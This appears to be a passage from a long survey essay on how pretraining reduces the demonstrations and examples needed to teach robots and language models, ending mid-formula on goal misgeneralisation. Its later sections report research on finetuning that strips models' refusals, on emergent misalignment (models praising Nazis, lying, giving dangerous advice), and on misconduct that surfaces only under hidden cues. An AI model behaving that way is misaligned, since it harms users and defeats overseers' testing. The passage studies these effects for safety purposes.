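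The team also discloses an error in its pretraining. The training software rescales each measurement, such as the position of a gripper, so that most values from a given data source fall between −1 and 1, but during pretraining it rescaled some data with the numbers for a different source. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, so the team retrained the generalist correctly and tested it, without finetuning, on the 16 simulated tasks. The correction made little difference in normal conditions, but under distribution shift the corrected model did better overall and on 4 individual tasks. The error therefore probably made pretraining look slightly less useful than it is. A more general weakness is that the statistics account for chance variation in the trials but not in training, because training every policy several times would have been very expensive.

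### Where the lead ends

Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, asked how many demonstrations a specialist needs to catch up with a pretrained policy. The robot, an SO-101 arm that costs a few hundred dollars in parts, had 30 seconds to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket, ignoring two red balls. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations, with each smaller set contained in the larger ones.

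The two best policies were ACT and π0.5. ACT learns the task from scratch, apart from an image encoder pretrained on photographs. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, is a vision-language-action model, meaning a pretrained image-and-text model further trained to output robot actions. Cowling froze its image-and-text part and finetuned the action expert, the part that produces the actions.

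| Demonstrations | ACT: successes | π0.5: successes | ACT: passes over the data | π0.5: passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 130 | 31 |
| 25 | 11 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 62 | 15 |
| 50 | 18 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 31 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 37 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 16 | 3.7 |
| 200 | 35 of 40 | 29 of 40 | 7.8 | 1.9 |

The pretrained model's lead at 12 and 25 demonstrations is far too large to be chance. ACT led by 18 percentage points at 100 demonstrations, but 40 attempts per model are too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about 25 points, so the experiment doesn't establish that ACT is better. Pretraining gave no measurable advantage with 100 or more demonstrations.

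The recordings show that most of π0.5's failures came after it reached the ball. With 25 or more demonstrations, it got its gripper to the ball in 37 or 38 of 40 attempts, but carried the ball in only 28 to 31. It learned to reach the ball from few demonstrations, and further demonstrations did little to improve its hold.

π0.5 may have stopped improving with more demonstrations because it had reached its limit or because training stopped too soon, and the results can't settle which. Cowling trained each kind of policy for the same number of steps however many demonstrations it had. For π0.5, this meant drawing 192,000 training samples. As the last two columns of the table show, the model saw each frame about 31 times when it had 12 demonstrations (about 6,200 frames), but fewer than twice when it had 200 (about 103,000 frames). The larger set gave it more variety but only about one-seventeenth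 as much practice on each frame. Training was also short, at 6,000 steps, while published recipes use 20,000 to 30,000 or more. The same doubt applies to ACT between 100 and 200 demonstrations.

This confound does not undermine the result at 12 and 25 demonstrations, where both models had the most practice on each example. Other weaknesses apply to all the results. The experiment used one task and one arm, the room was darker on the days when Cowling tested π0.5, and Cowling scored the attempts knowing which model was running. A later check against the recordings contradicted only 27 of 1,340 scores, so biased scoring probably had little effect.

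Toyota's specialists never matched the pretrained model on the hardest tasks, even with 229 to 533 real demonstrations. Slicing the apple can take three minutes, whereas a demonstration of moving the ball lasts about 17 seconds. Pretraining presumably keeps helping up to a larger number of demonstrations when a task is longer and harder, so 100 shouldn't be treated as a rule of thumb.

### The finetuning recipe

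The finetuning method can matter more than the number of demonstrations. Cowling first adapted π0.5 with LoRA, which adds two thin trainable matrices to each frozen matrix it adapts. This trained 2.7 million parameters, or 0.07 per cent of the model, and the resulting model succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts. When Cowling instead finetuned the whole action expert, about 17 per cent of the model, it succeeded in 130 of 200. Both runs used the same demonstrations, number of steps and learning rate.

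When Cowling raised the learning rate tenfold for one LoRA model, its successes rose from 0 in 10 to 5 in 10, so the earlier failures don't show that LoRA is unsuitable for robots. The original recipe had probably changed the model too little. A designer who tried only that recipe would have concluded that π0.5 was useless on this arm.

Cowling adopted the better recipe after a pilot model succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts on the real arm. Those attempts and the earlier failed ones also count as human feedback, as do discarded prompts.

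### Copied pauses

The waterfall recordings included people waiting for the clock to run out. Cowling's recordings had a similar fault, because they began with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds long, before the operator moved. Diffusion Policy, a policy trained from scratch, learned the pause so well that the arm never started in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the pauses from the demonstrations, the arm failed to start in only 15 of 150 attempts.

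Pretraining did not reliably prevent failures to start. SmolVLA, a small pretrained vision-language-action model, failed to start in 94 of 200 attempts after training on the uncut recordings. π0.5 and ACT always started after training on the same recordings. ACT may have avoided this failure because it predicts 3.3 seconds of movement at a time, which usually reaches past the end of the pause. That can't explain why π0.5 always started, since it predicts only about 1.7 seconds.

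Toyota's team removed the idle frames from the demonstrations it used for finetuning on simulated tasks, but left them in the pretraining data. Finetuning did not remove the tendency to stay still that the generalist had learned in pretraining. On one task, turning a cup upside down, the finetuned generalist stayed in its starting position in 89 of 200 runs. It succeeded 33.5 per cent of the time, against 68.5 per cent for the specialist.

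The Toyota team then removed the idle frames from the pretraining data as well. The robot started promptly, but without finetuning it did the wrong task more often. The team hypothesizes that the idle frames had trained the model to use the instruction, because before anything has moved, the scene alone doesn't show which task to do. A designer who cleaned the data for a good reason could therefore accidentally make the robot worse at following instructions.

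### How broad the pretraining has to be

*RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of pretraining tasks in a simulator of home kitchens. People controlled the simulated robot to record 100 demonstrations of each of 300 tasks. The researchers pretrained a model on either 50 or all 300 of these tasks, then finetuned it on 50 target tasks, 16 of which were not among the 300. NVIDIA had already pretrained the model, GR00T N1.5, on other robot data, so "no pretraining" here seems to mean none in these kitchens.

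With 50 demonstrations of each target task, the average success rate was 21.0 per cent without kitchen pretraining, 34.7 after pretraining on 50 tasks and 40.0 after 300. Pretraining on more tasks helped most with the 16 new tasks, where success rose from 11.2 per cent to 23.8 and then 32.3. With 500 demonstrations of each target task, the averages were much closer together, at 43.7, 50.0 and 52.5. The 300-task pretraining also used six times as many demonstrations as the 50-task pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from variety.

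The researchers also used software to generate 1,615 hours of additional demonstrations from the human ones, but adding these to the pretraining lowered the average from 40.0 to 35.9 per cent, apparently because their quality varied. Even so, the model did as well with 50 demonstrations per target task as it did with 150 and no kitchen pretraining, when it scored 34.3 per cent. This threefold saving is close to Toyota's.

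With these figures, the earlier formula C / (s − b) estimates how many tasks it takes for pretraining to save as many demonstrations as it used. Kitchen pretraining used 30,000 human demonstrations and then saved about 100 on each task, so it would take about 300 tasks. Toyota collected 64,262 demonstrations itself and saved 195 on the breakfast tray, so at that rate it would take about 330 tasks. Both estimates are rough because demonstrations differ in length and the savings differ between tasks. They suggest that a designer with ten tasks should adapt a model that somebody else has pretrained.

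Given only an instruction and no finetuning, the pretrained model succeeded in 41.9 per cent of attempts at single skills, such as opening a drawer, but almost never at long tasks that combined several. The BEHAVIOR contest also uses simulated household tasks of this kind.

### What finetuning erases

Finetuning a generalist on new tasks can make it worse at tasks it learned earlier. Nasiriany and colleagues taught a model single skills and then, in three further phases, longer and longer tasks. Its success rate on the single skills fell from 41.5 per cent after the first phase to 13.9 per cent after the second and 10.6 per cent after the last. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same weights serve all the tasks, and the finetuning objective measures only how well the policy predicts the new demonstrations. Finetuning will therefore make a weight change that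 slightly improves those predictions even if it ruins an older skill.

The new skill can also fail to transfer to other settings. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, taught a generalist policy to wipe a whiteboard and to put plates in a drying rack, using about 50 and 100 demonstrations respectively, recorded in a single setting. With standard methods, the finetuned robot succeeded 70 to 80 per cent of the time in that setting. With different objects, backgrounds or camera angles, it averaged 30 to 50 per cent, because it had also learned accidental features of the original setting.

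Their remedy is to average the weights from before and after finetuning:

merged weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × new weights.

The same formula is equivalent to old + α × (new − old), so α is the fraction of the change that the designer keeps. If α is 0.5, every weight is halfway between its old and new values. Merging requires no extra demonstrations and does not slow the robot down.

In changed settings, the merged policy succeeded nearly 80 per cent of the time on the whiteboard and more than 60 per cent on the plates. It also did about as well as the original generalist on 44 other real tasks. Choosing α requires some extra trials. The researchers tried a few values in one changed setting, then tested the policy in two others. If α is too small, the policy stays so close to the old one that it can't do the new task.

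A policy pretrained on more data gained more from merging, which suggests that merging recovers general ability the model already had. In simulation, averaging only the language part of the model worked about as well as averaging all of it. Yadav and colleagues say they don't fully understand why merging works, but it fits the earlier argument that staying close to the starting weights acts like a prior. Lowering α gives more weight to pretraining and less to the demonstrations, which would be unwise if the designer meant the demonstrations to correct something the pretrained model got wrong.

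### Practice that carries over to new tasks

Another way to avoid narrow finetuning is to train on many tasks at once. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) had π0.5 practise picking up household objects in simulation. Each combination of an object and a room counted as a task. The model started with a success rate of about 30 per cent and learned from its own attempts, without new demonstrations.

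Practising a single task made the model worse at picking up objects it hadn't practised with. As the researchers increased the number of tasks to 144, the model became better at this than it had been before practising. The best results were 58 percentage points above the starting model for familiar objects in new rooms, and 39 points above it for new objects.

These gains depended on a critic, a learned function that estimates how much future reward an action will lead to. In the simplest version, the policy stays frozen and proposes 32 movements, and the robot carries out the one the critic scores highest. A stronger version trains the policy to produce movements that score well. Finetuning the policy on its own successful attempts, without a critic, carried over much less to new tasks.

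Practising with more objects helped with both new objects and new rooms, whereas practising with one object in more rooms hardly helped with new objects. Transfer also depended on how closely the new tasks resembled the training tasks. Performance on forks and knives improved once the training set included spatulas, which need a similar grip, but the stronger version stayed far below the starting model on wine bottles. In a second simulator, where the tasks have less in common, training on more tasks only reduced the forgetting.

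The model made 28,800 attempts (20 at each of 144 tasks in each of 10 rounds), and the simulator determined whether each one succeeded. For a fuzzy task, a person or a reward model would have to judge success instead. Korniak and colleagues therefore show that an agent can improve broadly without new demonstrations, but only where success is easy to check. This leaves open whether the method would work with a reward model that is sometimes wrong.

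### The case for narrower models

In *Contact-Anchored Policies*, Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) argue that language is a poor way to tell a robot where to put its gripper. They trained three small policies: one for picking things up, one for opening doors and drawers, and one for closing them. Each policy receives the point in space where the robot should touch the object, rather than an instruction in words. For training, the researchers found this point by looking ahead in each recording to the moment of contact. In use, a person clicks on the object, or a vision-language model points to it when given a request such as "point to the red mug".

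People collected 23 hours of data with a handheld gripper in 424 places. In a test on a Franka arm with ten unfamiliar objects, the policy picked up the object 79 per cent of the time when a person chose the contact point and 81 per cent when a model chose it. A version of π0.5 trained for that type of arm succeeded 25 per cent of the time.

This is a good argument for specialising, but π0.5 was not finetuned for this test, and Toyota's results suggest that an unfinetuned generalist will often disappoint. The specialist also used a lot of data for a single task. The pick-up policy alone was trained on 14,606 demonstrations, 73 times Cowling's largest set. The resulting skill works with unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar rooms, which Cowling did not test.

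When a vision-language model chooses the contact point, the system also combines broad pretraining with task-specific learning. The pretrained model identifies which object the person means, and task-specific learning supplies the movement. The researchers then used another broad model, GPT-4o, to check each attempt and trigger a retry if it had failed. On a different robot, this raised the success rate for picking up objects from 83 to 90 per cent. In most of the remaining failures, GPT-4o had wrongly classified the attempt as successful.

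### A game agent, stage by stage

Jelley and colleagues had already separated the effects of pretraining, finetuning and preferences in 2024, in their game with three launch pads. An agent that acts at random never reaches a pad. An agent pretrained on general play reached one in 56 per cent of attempts, and in 89 per cent after finetuning on 300 selected demonstrations. An agent trained only on those demonstrations failed about 20 per cent of the time, roughly twice as often as the agent that was pretrained and then finetuned, which was also better at getting back on course after straying.

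These two stages taught the agent to reach a pad, but not which one the designer wanted. The demonstrations covered all three pads equally, and the finetuned agent went to each roughly equally often. The researchers used comparisons to train a reward model to identify the right pad. After about 100 examples, it predicted more than 90 per cent of held-out comparisons correctly. The researchers estimate that a person could have supplied these examples in less than an hour, although a rule supplied them in the experiment. After about a day's worth of play with this reward, the agent consistently went to the left pad.

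The right pad should have been just as easy, but after the same training the agent reached it only about 40 per cent of the time. Finetuning on the 300 demonstrations had made the agent more competent but removed some of the variety in its behaviour. It rarely went to the right pad when it started on the right-hand side, and reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that the agent tries. An agent that skipped the finetuning learned the two sides more evenly, though it ended up less reliable. The researchers solved the problem by finetuning the agent again before reinforcement learning, this time on the 20 per cent of its attempts that the reward model scored highest.

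### What a success rate leaves out

In these experiments, somebody had demonstrated the goals or written them down. Toyota's checklist for the breakfast tray covers whether the robot put the apple on the tray and whether the cups are upright. Under the console game's rule, the chosen pad comes first and the faster route second, and the designer wants nothing else. The experiments therefore measure how many demonstrations an agent needs to learn a demonstrated behaviour. When demonstrations are scarce, pretraining can cut that number to a third or less, if the designer finetunes the model well.

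These experiments provide little evidence about unstated wishes. The tests under distribution shift come closest, since someone who demonstrates wiping a whiteboard presumably wants the robot to handle other whiteboards too. But those tests change the surroundings and keep the goal the same. To test an unstated wish, an experimenter could place a full glass of water between the arm and the ball, after giving only demonstrations without a glass. If the arm knocked the glass over but still delivered the ball in time, the trial would count as a success under Cowling's rule.

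## Language-model experiments: prompts, examples and finetuning

A language model finetuned to write code will still answer questions about medicine, money or what it would do as ruler of the world, whereas researchers can test little about a robot arm trained to move a ball except how it moves things. With language models, they can therefore measure how much data it takes to teach a model a new goal, then look for changes in behavior that the designer never asked for.

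### How many examples a prompt is worth

Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, made an early estimate of how many labelled examples a prompt can replace. They finetuned the same pretrained model, RoBERTa-large, in two ways. The first added a new output layer, which at the start has no connection to the meaning of the answers. The second turned each question into a text with a blank to fill. For a yes-or-no question about a passage, the model received the passage and the question, then filled the blank with "Yes" or "No". They trained both versions on the same labelled examples, from 10 up to the full dataset, with four runs at each size.

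Plotting accuracy against the number of examples gives one curve for each version. At any accuracy that both versions reach, the horizontal gap between the curves is the number of examples the prompt saves. Le Scao and Rush averaged that gap:

average advantage = area between the curves / height of the accuracy range they share.

On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the prompt was worth about 3,500 examples. It was worth about 750 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and about 280 on RTE, a smaller test of the same kind as MNLI. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the prompt was worth minus 424 examples, because the version with a head learned faster.

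These savings came only partly from telling the model what the task was. To test this, Le Scao and Rush replaced answer words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names. On MNLI, this reduced the benefit by only about 150 examples, which is within the margin of error, so nearly all the benefit came from presenting the text in a form that resembled pretraining. On RTE, the whole benefit came from the meaning of the answer words.

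The figures are dated because the experiment used RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters, and measured how much a prompt adds to finetuning. Today's models can often do such tasks from the prompt alone.

### A thousand examples, and what they prove

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked how little data it takes to turn a pretrained model into a chatbot. They finetuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts with good answers. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing collection of tasks. They did not use a reward model or comparisons between answers.

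Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA or saw no clear difference in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65 per cent of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size finetuned on 52,000 examples. The quality of the examples mattered more than their quantity. In a separate test with a smaller model, filtering the examples raised the average score by half a point on a six-point scale.

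LIMA relied on more human data than its thousand training examples. The team used 50 more prompts to pick the final version of the model by hand. It also wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and acknowledges that the people who wrote the training and test prompts had been in contact. The model learned some of the team's wishes less well than others. Only 13 training examples showed it declining a harmful request, and it responded safely to just 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

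Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis" based on these results. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If this is right, a designer mostly needs to select behaviour the model can already produce.

Two tests found limits to this. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), 1,000 examples of the task gave much better results than 1,000 LIMA-style examples on school maths and on questions that require several steps. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) measured how much of a chatbot's training a pretrained model gains when only its output layer is changed. This change made the model safe and removed toxic language, but left a gap in maths and truthfulness.

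Part of the disagreement was about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a measure. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ.

The program can contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of weight changes, so all three can be measured on one scale. Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so the researchers searched for short ones, and their figures are upper limits on its length.

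The pretrained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent on school maths without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, OLMo 3 32B, to 72.2 per cent. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 per cent, and much longer ones hardly improved on that. Prompts worked best among the shortest programs, finetuning on a few examples among those of medium length, and stored weight changes among the longest.

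This supports the claim that the ability was mostly there already. The measure leaves out the search for the program, so the result doesn't mean that a designer needs to supply only 545 bytes of data. The researchers drew the examples in their prompts from a large set of solved problems and tried many settings. The tasks also had answers that a program could score, so the result may not apply to something like a scenic picture.

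Short prompts also benefit from feedback that other people gave earlier. For the pretrained version of SmolLM3, a smaller model, maths scores levelled off only when programs reached about 6 gigabytes. After the developers' own finetuning and feedback stages, scores improved little beyond about 1.25 kilobytes. Those stages included the training questions for the maths test, which could explain part of the effect. Still, a designer who gets good results from one sentence is probably relying on a lot of human data that others paid to collect.

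### Where small finetuned models win

A designer with labelled data could finetune a small pretrained model instead of using a large one. Ghosh and colleagues cite a comparison on text classification whose title puts the break-even point at 100 labelled samples. According to *Prompting Strategies for Language Model-Based Item Generation in K-12 Education* (2025), Bucher and Martini found in 2024 that small finetuned models consistently beat larger ones given only an instruction, including at classifying sentiment and emotion.

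Small finetuned models also do well on material that is rare in pretraining. *MELABenchv1* (2025) compares models on tasks in Maltese. With one example in the prompt, the best large models nearly matched a small finetuned model on sentiment analysis but stayed significantly behind it on most other tasks. In *One Request, Multiple Experts* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model finetuned on 1,680 samples was substantially more accurate than two general models at adjusting a computer model of a power grid.

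Examples can work better than an instruction on a fuzzy task such as sentiment labeling. Someone has to decide whether "not bad" counts as positive, and a few hundred labeled examples convey many such decisions that the designer would struggle to list in a prompt.

The small finetuned models' wins should be discounted somewhat, because the large models they were compared with often had no examples or only one, and are a year or more old. Some scores also reward matching the reference answer's wording, which finetuning teaches directly. *Identifying and Addressing User-level Security Concerns in Smart Homes Using "Smaller" LLMs* (2025) reports F1 scores, which measure agreement with the reference, of 0.52 for the small finetuned model T5-base and 0.45 for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. On another measure, T5-base only approached the larger model. *Task-Specific Efficiency Analysis*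 (2026) ranks models by a ratio that combines performance with efficiency, so a model can rank higher because it is more efficient.

### The same facts in the prompt or in the weights

The comparisons so far mostly test a model on questions like those in its training data. A designer also wants the model to draw the right conclusions from what it has learned. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in the prompt or by finetuning, then tested what it could infer (*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*).

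The researchers made up the facts so that the model could not have met them in pretraining. Some were comparisons between invented things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the test asked whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Others were pairs of premises, such as "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon", from which it follows that all troff are yomp. The largest dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects, modelled on real ones but with nonsense names, in 2,200 short documents. The researchers also used an existing set of one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities, with the name first in training and the description first in the test.

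The celebrity test produced the widest gap between prompting and finetuning. With all the descriptions in the prompt, the model answered almost perfectly. After finetuning, it scored near zero because it always chose names it had learned to produce at the end of other sentences. Prompting also beat finetuning by a large margin on the paired premises and by a smaller one on the invented comparisons.

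In the set of categories, finetuning did somewhat better at reversals, perhaps because the model could also infer the answer from related facts. If a model has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, it can guess that an eagle is a bird. The prompt still did better overall. Neither method did well when the training data said only which larger category a category belongs to.

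As a remedy, Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write out the missing inferences. The model rephrased and reversed single sentences. It also received the whole training set in its prompt and listed what followed from each document. Finetuning on the original data plus these inferences consistently worked better than finetuning on the original data alone, and often better than putting the data in the prompt. The method needs more computing but no more human data.

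A model finetuned on a designer's rule may repeat the rule without applying it. For example, a model finetuned on "water destroys village crops" might not mention crops when someone asks what to watch out for near a village. Finetuning the model on its own inferences from the rule can help, but this is risky when the inferences are about a person's wishes. Anyone can check whether "glon are less dangerous" follows, but a wrong inference about what a designer would want is harder to catch, and finetuning will train the mistake into the model.

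The experiment used one model, which is now old, and the researchers note that newer reasoning models need testing. Nonsense words may also have hurt the prompted model's performance. Documents in long prompts interfered with one another, so for the largest datasets the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt.

### Harmless data and lost refusals

Finetuning can also change behaviour that the new data don't cover. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested whether the chatbots still refuse after further training in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They gave 330 harmful requests to finetuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, and GPT-4 scored each reply for harm from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5.

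Deliberate attacks needed few examples. Finetuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8 to 91.8 per cent. Finetuning on ten examples that contained no toxic content but taught the model to put obedience first produced a rate of 87.3 per cent.

The result for Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions and answers not designed to cause harm, matters more to an ordinary designer. After one pass of finetuning on it, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a harmfulness rate of 31.8 per cent. Mixing in 250 examples of refusals lowered the rate to 21.8 per cent, but 1,000 examples did no better, at 22.1 per cent. In both cases the model was still less safe than before finetuning.

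Qi and colleagues suggest two causes. One is catastrophic forgetting, which also made the kitchen robots lose their single skills. The other is a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, in which a model trained only on examples where the assistant complies learns to comply. High learning rates and small batches made the damage worse. These models are several generations old, so the reported rates are out of date, but a designer who wants to keep the refusals still has to provide for that in the data or the training method.

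### Narrow training, broad misconduct

Finetuning can make a model comply with harmful requests. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that it can also make a model give harmful responses that nobody asked for. They finetuned models on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them.

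After finetuning on these answers, GPT-4o misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Models with this problem scored only 47.4 per cent on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Betley's team named the effect emergent misalignment.

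Two control datasets narrowed down the cause. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it wrote the same flawed code, but users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class about security. Neither dataset made the model misbehave on the standard questions. The second control is more revealing because its code is identical to the original dataset's and only the apparent reason for writing it differs. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a goal can't be inferred from behaviour alone. Here pretraining seems to have supplied the missing assumption that someone who slips flaws into code without being asked probably means harm.

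Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of bad advice produced broad misalignment, while good advice on the same subjects did not. Subtly wrong advice, which a designer is less likely to notice, produced slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice.

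The share of bad data needed to produce the effect depends on the subject. The effect appeared when a quarter of the health-advice examples were wrong, but for code it took three quarters. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time while staying coherent.

### Why the broad change is easier to learn

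A model could fit the insecure code by learning to write flawed code without changing its other behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue this narrow change is harder to induce than the broad one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for the narrow solution by varying the learning schedule, but found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well and behaved better elsewhere. This result is consistent with Soligo and colleagues' argument, though it doesn't prove that the narrow solution is out of reach.

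Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model already contains. Pretraining text is full of characters who behave badly in every part of life, and a model needs some internal representation of them to predict that text. Strengthening this representation immediately makes flawed code more likely, so training on flawed code strengthens it, which also makes the characters' other bad behavior more likely. Even reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score and no examples to copy, produced broad misalignment when the score rewarded bad advice. The researchers take this as a sign that the broad change is easy to specify.

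To test the explanation, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona", responds mostly to the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it in the finetuned models reduced misbehaviour.

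In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature raised misalignment to as much as 62 per cent. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Li and colleagues dispute that finetuning switches the model to an evil character. They measured how far each test prompt lay from the centre of the finetuning data in the original model's internal activity. The finetuned model gave more evil answers to prompts nearer the centre, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. A model that was only told to act evil showed no such pattern. Misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 per cent when they changed only the format, rewriting advice as code or code as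 advice.

The correlation is weaker than it sounds, because it describes averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at whichever layer gave the best fit. The two accounts could also both be true. Finetuning may strengthen features for bad characters, while a prompt's resemblance to the training data determines how strongly those features affect the answer. That would explain why the change is broad but uneven.

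The amount of bad behaviour in a model's pretraining data may also matter. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied this amount in an artificial setting with 96 combinations of subject and task. When the trained task was hard to learn, more exposure in pretraining raised the strength of later misbehaviour outside that task from about 0.20 to 0.37 of its strength on the task itself. When the task was easy, exposure made little difference.

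### Remedies that hide the problem

Finetuning on a few good examples can appear to undo emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues finetuned a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code, and misaligned answers almost disappeared. Using the same number of examples of good health advice instead reduced misaligned answers to 0.5 per cent, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) urges caution about such results. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to realign the model at once, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the lengths matched, the model could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

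A more serious doubt concerns the test questions. Dubiński and colleagues applied common remedies, then asked the usual questions both plainly and with a cue from the training data, such as an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

| Finetuning data | Model | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
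| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

Diluting the bad data therefore hid most of the problem. Harmless training afterwards worked much better but didn't quite remove the effect. The last row revises one of Betley's controls, in that a stated good reason protected GPT-4.1 on plain questions but not on questions phrased in similar teaching language. The corresponding rate in GPT-4o was only 0.3 per cent.

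As another remedy, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) adds a line to every training prompt telling the model that it is a malicious, evil assistant. The flawed code then fits the prompt, so learning to write it requires less change to the model's usual character. After training, the designer removes the line, and broad misalignment is much lower.

Dubiński and colleagues found that the misconduct could return under other prompts, including one that asked for a direct, honest assistant. They also trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, using a prompt about adopting an unexpected character. The model then almost never called itself Hitler without a prompt, but could do so when told never to adopt unexpected characters. The words shared by the two prompts seem to have mattered more than the instruction's meaning. Training models on their own answers reduced such effects in some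 models, but not reliably.

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compares several remedies and favours mixing carefully selected safety examples into the finetuning data. As little as 5 per cent extra data gave good results, and the model could still learn the intended task. Given what happened with diluted data, a designer who uses this method should also test the model with cues from the task.

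### Choosing between a prompt and light finetuning

A prompt is the sensible first attempt when the designer can say what they want. It needs almost no data, and the model can combine its contents flexibly. It fails when the intent consists of many small conventions that nobody can list, when the subject is rare in pretraining, or when the instructions grow so long that they interfere with one another. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, 2026) reports that narrow examples in a prompt can also produce broad misalignment, even with the weights unchanged, though the designer can at least delete those examples.

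Finetuning is worth its risks when the designer has a few hundred good examples of something a prompt has failed to convey. Models trained on identical code learned different lessons depending on why the user wanted it, so a designer with a good reason for an odd-looking answer should include that reason in the example. Someone training an assistant to give very short medical answers, for instance, could state that the users are doctors who have the full record in front of them. Otherwise the model might learn to be careless with patients.

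Besides measuring success on the task, the designer should compare the model's responses to harmful requests and unrelated questions before and after finetuning, with some of the questions written in the style of the training data. These tests may still miss misaligned behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. A tester who didn't know about the fish recipes would have had no reason to try that prompt.

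## Experiments in which the training data fit several goals

The insecure-code examples fit at least two lessons, "write flawed code" and "be malicious". Some experiments create this kind of ambiguity deliberately. The experimenter picks two goals that require the same action in every training situation, trains the agent, and then tests it in a situation where the goals require different actions.

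More data of the same kind can't favour either goal, so the agent's choice must come from something else, such as the learning algorithm, the network's architecture or what the model learned earlier. The experimenter has to check that the agent is still competent in the new situation, and know how often an agent that ignored the goal would reach it by luck.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known case involves agents with no pretraining. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. The agents learned from the screen, earning 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, against a wall. When the experimenters moved it,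 the agents still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

This is goal misgeneralisation: the reward function is correct and the agent keeps its skills, but it pursues a different goal in new situations. Langosco and colleagues define it by comparing two explanations of the agent's path τ through the test environment:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

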